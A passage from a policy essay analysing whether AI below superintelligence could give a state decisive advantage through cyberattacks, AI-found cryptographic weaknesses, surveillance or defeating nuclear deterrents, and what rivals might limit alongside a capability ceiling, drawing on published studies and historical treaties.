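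Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is exploiting it, for example by working out the exact input that gives control of the program.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

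The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might also have found many more flaws if companies had spent that much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Its main advantages in finding flaws may be that it generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

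The British government's AI Security Institute tested whole attacks as well as individual skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one simulation on three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A major power's most important military networks are presumably well defended, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could disable them.

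Anthropic's lead didn't last long. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September, OpenAI had said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. An American quoted by Defense One in July estimated that China was three to five months behind. A lead that short could still be useful if the leader used it to break into networks, because the intruders might stay there after the rival's AI had caught up. But the rival could use its improved AI to look for them.

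### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, though at different speeds. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Suppose repairs take 20 days. If writing an exploit takes 30 days, most machines are repaired before it is ready, but if AI cuts that to one day, attackers have 19 days to use it. Epoch AI expects that repairs will need to be much faster once abilities like those of Mythos are widely available.

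Defenders' great advantage is that they can examine their own systems openly and fix what they find. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used frontier models to do the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the AI model Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

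How much an attacker gains from AI depends heavily on whether the defenders have good AI too. Suppose a country's critical software contains 1,000 serious flaws and an attacker's AI finds 80 per cent of them. If the two sides' discoveries are independent, the attacker has 640 usable flaws when defenders with only older tools have repaired 20 per cent, but 160 when defenders with equally good AI have repaired 80 per cent. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves the attacker with even fewer.

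A ceiling on AI capability could therefore help defenders by letting them catch up, and RAND also expects cyber defence to gain in the long run. The danger is greatest before defenders catch up, and for organisations that can't repair their systems quickly. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that hospitals and water treatment plants were among their main concerns. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also wrote of a "defenders' window", in which AI could fix weaknesses that had built up for years.

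### The weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Codebreaking differs from ordinary hacking because one discovery can affect millions of systems. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key. They then use that key to encrypt their messages with a faster method such as AES. Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Its most common forms, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time.

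A large quantum computer could solve those problems, so NIST, the American standards agency, has chosen "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Governments and companies were already moving to them when AI began finding weaknesses.

| Announced in 2026 | What AI found | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES | None on systems in use |
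| 30 November | A theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | None at present |
| 2 to 5 December | Undisclosed weaknesses in some cryptography in use | No immediate threat to the public, according to officials and the companies |

Mythos Preview made the July discoveries, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack on HAWK took it about 60 hours of research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other attack was on AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that it was 200 to 1,000 times faster than the best attack by human researchers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK result by running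 the code for a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing it recover the secret keys.

The November attack concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Anthropic said the attack posed no practical threat but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

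### What the December findings do not break

The more serious warning came on 2 December, when the NSA (2026), the American agency that breaks codes and protects secret networks, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

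Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice research. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

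Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk, as Tsai (2026) records in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. The NSA's guidance offers 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. This guidance suggests that the agency doesn't think all RSA has failed.

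Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. He said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

A real weakness in an encryption system can still take more computing power to exploit than almost anyone has. Breaking a system with a security rating of 112 bits, the usual rating for 2,048-bit RSA, should take about 5 × 10^33 steps. The real improvements on this figure are secret, so the two used here are invented. A discovery that made the attack a thousand times easier would leave 5 × 10^30 steps, still far too many for anybody. One that made it a million times easier would leave 5 × 10^27, only about 15 times the number of arithmetic operations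 that xAI used to train Grok 3. Each step would take more than one operation, so the total would be higher, but a government with enormous data centres might be able to break a few carefully chosen keys.

### What could a state do with a secret lead in codebreaking?

A state that could break a rival's cryptography could read its messages and learn its plans. It might also be able to forge digital signatures, which would let it pass off malicious software as a genuine update. That could be more dangerous than reading messages, because a single forged update might give the attacker access to thousands of systems.

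A lead in codebreaking can end suddenly. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could not read their messages for about ten months. Even when the Allies could read the messages, they could not safely act on everything they learned, because the Germans might have realised that their codes were insecure. They also still needed ships and aircraft to sink the submarines.

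Changing codes doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. Soviet agencies made a mistake when preparing some of their code pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers were still working on the old messages in 1980. Their work, known as Venona, helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Some kinds of information, such as a ship's position, are useless after a few days, but a diplomatic message from 2026 may still be embarrassing in 2036.

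The switch to post-quantum standards will take years but is well under way. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, Whitehouse said. In the United States, new national security equipment must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. An executive order signed in June gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, according to The Hacker News (2026). The earlier target was 2035.

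If the December discoveries had stayed secret, a government that knew about them might have had an advantage for four or five years, until its rivals finished preparing for quantum computers. Forged signatures would have worked longest. The NSA warns that some devices can't easily change the cryptography that checks their software, so their owners may have to replace the hardware.

Keeping such a secret for that long would be difficult, though. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably could too. The rival might also have protected its most sensitive networks in other ways. For example, the NSA's December guidance tells operators to remove certain methods, none of which the agency approves for use in American national security systems.

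The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is replacing its public-key cryptography anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI can test the new methods before everyone depends on them, as it did with HAWK. The November result on lattices makes his argument less reassuring, because AI may also find weaknesses in standards that governments have already chosen.

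### Reading everything

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. If an agency intercepts 100 million messages a day and a person needs a minute to read each one, reading them all would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. Human-level AI could translate and read every message, and remember a name that appeared once in another language two years earlier.

Important messages would still be hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million messages are important, and that AI recognises 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Analysts would receive 900 important messages and about 100,000 useless ones. A second, equally accurate check would reduce this to 810 important messages and about 100 useless ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. A state with more chips can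 run more checks than a rival with the same model.

AI could also track people and military units by combining phone records, camera footage, payments and satellite images. For example, software can learn that a general's driver always buys fuel the day before an inspection. But in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, Maven was much worse than human analysts at identifying objects, though it has improved since.

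There is better evidence on persuasion. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater about 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those details it had no clear advantage. The participants had agreed to a short debate, whereas a foreign government would first have to get people to listen. Persuasion could still matter in a close election or a divided country, but it is a slow and unreliable way to disable a rival.

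### How would officials respond to a sudden lead?

A government might respond to a rival's new abilities before it knew how good they were. In RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercises, players acting as senior American officials face a sudden Chinese lead in cyber capability. The exercises are part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which each scenario is both an acute crisis and a sign that AI may be about to transform the world. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In another scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, the players formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response.

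Predd and colleagues tested a related scenario, "Two Moonshots", and found that players who saw an advantage in moving first favoured more aggressive responses. This matters for a cyber lead because the weaker side can't easily tell how large the lead is. Officials who have just learned that a rival can break into their networks might assume that their power grid and missiles are compromised too. They could disconnect important systems and hunt for intruders, but they might also decide to use their own cyberweapons before the rival found and disabled them.

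CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis set in the summer of 2027, and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The real events of December were calmer but still caused alarm. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and one American official told reporters that "people don't need to hoard food", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). This happened even though friendly companies had found the weaknesses and reported them promptly. If officials had first learned of the weaknesses from a Chinese attack, they would have had much less information and time.

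### Superhuman ability in a single field

A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, but nobody would call it superintelligent, because it can't do anything else. An AI system could likewise be far better than any human at codebreaking and still be worse than an ordinary manager at running an office.

A ceiling based on general capability would therefore allow some dangerous systems. If inspectors tested AI in 20 fields and forbade only systems that were far above human level in most of them, a system that was far above human level only at codebreaking would pass. A limit on training compute might not rule it out either, since a specialised system may need much less compute than a general one. Barnett and Scher thought a cautious government might choose this kind of system.

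The signatories could add a separate limit on hacking and codebreaking. But defenders need the same skills to find flaws in their own software and to test new cryptography, so a strict limit would leave old weaknesses in place for anyone who cheated. It also wouldn't undo discoveries already made. Once AI has found a weakness in a cipher, people can write it down and exploit it with ordinary computers, even if they later switch off the AI.

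## Could AI below superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Subnuclear dominance becomes a strategic monopoly only if the leader can destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons. AI below superintelligence will probably make those weapons easier to find. But an attacker would have to stop nearly all of them at once, and most recent studies suggest that a major power could prevent this, especially if it had similar AI.

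### What would an attacker have to defeat?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, which means retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to prevent a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the weapons (a "counterforce" attack), cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

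Russia and China keep missiles in submarines, in underground silos and on large trucks. The United States has no missile trucks because the public would object to them. Britain relies on submarines alone, so a breakthrough in finding submarines might disarm Britain but would leave Russia with hundreds of other missiles.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen with sonar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. An attacker would have to find every one at sea, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

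AI could help find submarines by picking out faint sounds, combining sonar with magnetic and satellite data, and steering large numbers of underwater drones. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, also thinks that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding their stealth. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network cuts an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Even that might not be enough to defeat a deterrent, because if ten submarines are at sea and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does.

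More recent academic studies are much more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, found that of the technologies expected to expose submarines, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because more sensitive detectors also raise more false alarms, a trade-off that software can't fully escape. Warming seas may also be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warmer water is shortening the range of sonar in most of the areas it covers.

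Radar satellites have trouble detecting submarines that move slowly at depth. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that a submarine moving at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests adding satellites with lasers that can detect submarines down to 200 metres. Lasers need clear weather, though, and Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously.

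The drones would need much better sensors. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres away. Fetter and Sankaran think a quantum sensor working at the theoretical limit might extend this to 10 kilometres. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Watching 20 million of those continuously would take about 64,000 of these ideal sensors, or about 70 million sensors with a range of 300 metres.

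Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, in waters that their ships, aircraft and mines protect. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help most in such waters, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than near its enemy's. The United States also had 50 attack submarines to send there in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. If those waters became unsafe, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine could follow.

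### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier for AI to find. Governments display them in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train software to recognise them in satellite images. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

To track mobile launchers, the attacker would need radar satellites, because ordinary cameras can see the ground only about 30 per cent of the time. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald (2021) calculated that this would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for the large ones that American planners considered in 2007. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite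 surveys about a hundredth of the area that a large one does. A hundred small satellites would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so using them would save at most about half the cost of a large one.

Tracking matters because launchers can move while a warhead is on its way. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. An attacker whose warheads each destroy any launcher within 3 kilometres would need at least 11 to cover that area. If AI could follow the launcher and redirect the warhead until the last minute, one warhead would be enough. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area, though in practice the launcher would have to keep mostly to roads.

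The defender also has cheap ways to confuse the search, such as nets over roads and decoy trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if software mistook only one in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. For 100 launchers, that would mean 10,000 false targets, and no country has that many warheads.

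*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) adds that other scholars underestimate how many launchers would survive because they assume that crews will operate them badly. However, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that Russia and China both keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. This is a serious weakness, because a surprise attack could catch them there without sophisticated tracking.

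### Silos and command systems

Silos can't move and their positions are known, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. AI could help engineers design more accurate missiles. The attacker's bigger difficulty is that the defender may launch its own missiles as soon as it detects an attack, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. Pimpale doubts that hackers could shut down a warning system but thinks AI could find flaws that let them confuse or delay it. Defenders can make this harder by replacing a few large warning satellites with hundreds of small ones.

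Hacking is also the most plausible way for AI to help against the systems that carry launch orders. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. States protect such systems partly by air-gapping them, which means keeping them physically separate from other networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says AI would have no reliable way across an air gap. The Stuxnet attack on Iran did cross one, but an attacker trying to defeat a nuclear deterrent would need to cross many at the same time.

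The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might still delay a response long enough to help an attacker find more of the weapons.

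### Missile defence

An attacker that failed to destroy a few weapons could try to shoot down the missiles carrying them. Pimpale notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, and it would have a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all if the interceptors' failures were independent.

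One submarine with 200 warheads would overwhelm this defence. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the United States would need 13 interceptors for each warhead, or 2,600 in total. If every warhead came with nine convincing decoys, it would need 26,000. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would try to hide what its decoys look like or make its missile tests misleading.

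Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he thinks AI could make affordable. A rival would see them going up and could prepare other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. A desperate government might also try to smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

### A hundred launchers

Even very good weapons can leave a few targets intact. Suppose an attacker tries to destroy 100 mobile launchers and has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is *p*¹⁰⁰.

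| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers destroys most of them, but has only about a one in 170 chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 per cent chance that none survives, it needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one, which means cutting its failure rate by a factor of 500. The defender can respond by buying more launchers. If it has 200 and the attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that none survives falls to about one in 28,000.

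Real failures are often linked, which can make the estimate of 0.6 per cent far too low. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new kind of camouflage fools the attacker's software completely and all 100 launchers survive, and a 95 per cent chance that the attack destroys them all. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives is now 95 per cent.

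Other links make the estimate too high. If the attacker has only 95 missiles for the 100 launchers, and each missile destroys one launcher, five launchers always survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is then zero, although each launcher again has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed.

An attacker could also overlook a weakness that all its sensors share. It might believe it has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and so expect a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a way to fool every sensor, the true chance of destroying them all is only about 89 per cent.

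This last mistake is realistic. Fetter and Sankaran report that an image altered to fool one recognition program often fools others, even ones that work quite differently. An enemy can create such images without seeing inside the program. Adding a second program to check the first may therefore protect much less than it seems to.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Scholars worried about counterforce long before recent progress in AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. Pimpale draws on their 2017 finding that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, which causes little or no fallout. Pimpale thinks this could mean that a disarming strike kills tens of thousands of people instead of millions,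 so leaders might be less horrified by the idea.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could do things that accuracy alone can't, such as locating submarines. They expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, but that doesn't show what a more limited AI could do. Pimpale's argument is more relevant to AI below superintelligence because it needs only AI that can do most engineering and office work. He expects such AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, so that a leader could afford enough satellites, drones and interceptors to disarm a rival.

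He compares what each side must spend to cancel out the other's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. In his example of how AI could reverse this, the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring it level with the cost of the missile.

Even a tenfold cost cut looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, rockets would become only two or three times cheaper. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. He may be right, but nearly everything would have to get cheaper for a tenfold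 saving.

His argument also depends on a large gap between the two sides' AI. If both can cut their costs tenfold, the interceptor costs $1 million and the missile $100,000, so the interceptor still costs ten times as much. A ceiling on AI capability that let rivals catch up would therefore considerably weaken the case that a disarming strike could succeed. The leader might still succeed by spending far more than its rival, if its economy had become many times larger.

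### Why might deterrence hold?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would make a disarming strike reliable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform correctly at almost the same moment. Meanwhile, the defender would be deploying many decoys and moving its forces at random, and AI can't predict random choices, however intelligent it is.

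Fearon relies partly on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible even for a quantum computer. This objection is stronger here than in an ordinary battle, because an approximate answer might miss a submarine. But it doesn't prove that every real case would be too hard to solve. Geist's point about deception seems more important, since AI-run decoys and false radio signals could hide missile launchers as well as armies.

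The main uncertainty is whether countries could adapt quickly enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each new way of finding weapons to lead to new ways of hiding them, as happened throughout the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear weapons.

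Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the answer, since the defender might have no time to respond. A ceiling that prevented an intelligence explosion would make such a takeoff much less likely. A defender with mediocre AI could also protect itself with simple measures if it had a few years to build them.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An army can test a missile or a tracking program, but it can't practise destroying another country's entire nuclear force while that country does its best to survive. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99.99 per cent of the time, an attacker would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. It could test some parts of the attack that often, but not the whole attack.

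Tests of the parts can also mislead. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from one angle, then tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to change its software 11 times before it worked against these missiles. An attacker in a nuclear war would have no time for such corrections.

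The same difficulty applies to hacking. Testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack, so hackers would have to practise on a model of a network they knew only partly. An AI system might give a president a precise estimate of the chance of success, but the president would have little way to tell whether it was right.

### The danger of a strike that would fail

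A government may fear a disarming strike even if its rival would never dare try one. Fetter and Sankaran warn that in a crisis, ordinary electronic spying on a command system might look like preparation for an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take in using AI for nuclear purposes. A government that expected its rival's AI to improve rapidly might rush unreliable AI into its own warning system.

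The frightened government could also put its missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them. These steps would make a disarming strike less attractive to the rival, but an accidental launch more likely. In a crisis, the government might even fire first for fear of losing its weapons. It might also attack the rival's satellites or data centres before the threat was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

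A conventional war could create the same fear by accident. Some Chinese regional missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If the United States attacked them to protect Taiwan, China might think a disarming strike had begun. China might also attack American warning satellites to weaken missile defences in the Pacific, and the United States might then conclude that China was about to launch nuclear weapons.

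A state can reduce these dangers without attacking first by making its forces easier to protect and harder to find. This costs money and takes time, so the state has to start before its fear becomes urgent.

### Coercing a rival that can still retaliate

Nuclear weapons limit coercion without preventing it. Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by showing how much nuclear risk it will accept. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that matter enough to Russia.

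A leader in AI could exploit this by demanding things that aren't worth a nuclear war. Suppose it uses drones and cyberattacks to seize disputed islands, worth 9 to its rival on an arbitrary scale. The rival can't win them back by conventional means. It could put its nuclear forces on alert, but that carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war, in which it would lose 1,000. The expected loss is 10, more than the islands are worth, so the rival gives them up.

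If the leader instead demanded a change of government, and the current rulers valued staying in power at 200, they would accept almost a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war to prevent it. The leader would face the same danger for something it probably wanted less.

Small demands can add up, though. Ten demands worth 9 each come to 90, so a rival that expected all ten would do better to resist the first. The leader would therefore have to persuade the rival that each demand was the last. Cyberattacks might help because some are reversible. The leader could cut off a city's electricity for a day, restore it, and promise not to cut it off again if the rival agreed to its terms.

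The leader could also put pressure on countries that the rival wants to protect but wouldn't risk its own cities for. It could blockade them, disable their ports or defeat their armies, and leave the rival to decide whether to escalate. This would be more effective if AI gave the leader a large conventional advantage, because the rival would have few ways to respond without nuclear weapons. It would also be more dangerous, because a state that is losing badly has the most reason to try nuclear escalation. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* cites Lieber and Press's argument that conventional wars are increasing the threat of coercive nuclear escalation.

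Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. A state with only subnuclear dominance would have to be even more careful. It would need to convince its rival that the rival's nuclear forces were safe, which would be difficult if its own satellites and drones were already good at finding missile launchers.

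## What else would rivals have to limit for a ceiling to calm the race?

If AI below a ceiling can still bring large gains, rivals would also have to limit some of the other things that turn AI into power, or make falling behind safer. The most useful additions would probably be protection for each side's nuclear forces and an agreed ratio of AI chips. The United States and China have agreed to neither. By the American account, they reached an understanding in November 2026 about human control of military AI, but it would not limit most of the competition.

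### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when rivals limit their most powerful weapon and little else. The United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford, and Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on its navy. Together with France and Italy, they agreed to scrap dozens of ships and build almost no new battleships for ten years. They also capped the total size of their battleship fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

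The treaty limited a cruiser, the next largest type of warship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but didn't limit how many a navy could have. Few existing cruisers were that big, but all five navies then started building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on how many each should have, and the three largest navies didn't agree to limit their cruiser fleets until 1930. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. The Japanese pair, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

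The treaty still reduced the danger for a time. A cruiser cost far less than a battleship and was no match for one in a gun battle, so a navy had less to gain by winning a race to build cruisers. The limits on battleships lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. A ceiling on AI might not reduce the gains from winning as much, because a million extra copies of a permitted AI could perhaps do some of the work of a superintelligence.

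Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. They believed an attacking fleet had to be about 50 per cent larger than the defending one. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent larger than Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent larger. Japan accepted 60 per cent partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without a strong base nearby, the larger American fleet was less of a threat.

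### Counting chips

Under a ceiling, the number of AI workers a state can run depends mainly on its chips, so a limit on computing power would reduce the remaining advantage. Suppose a treaty cuts one state's computing power from five times its rival's to twice. Its advantage in hacking, which involves very little physical work, falls from nearly fivefold to nearly twofold. Its advantage in a weapons project that spends half its time on physical work falls only from 1.67-fold to 1.33-fold.

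A fixed limit on computing power would hold back hospitals and factories as well as armies. A fixed ratio between the rivals' computing power would be easier to accept, because both economies could keep adding chips. The treaty would have to measure computing power rather than count chips, since a state could double its computing power by replacing every chip with one twice as fast.

Inspectors could count chips, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe chips that could determine which country they are in by timing signals from several known places, need regular permission to keep running, or connect only to chips on an approved list. But they propose these features mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, and China would be unlikely to run its economy on chips that someone in Washington could switch off. They also suggest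 putting tamper-evident cameras in declared data centres, which would require less trust.

Enforcing a ratio between rivals' chip stocks takes less precise inspection than enforcing a ban on superintelligence. One secret training run could defeat the ban, but a state that hid 3 per cent of its chips would gain only about 3 per cent more AI workers.

### Limits on military uses

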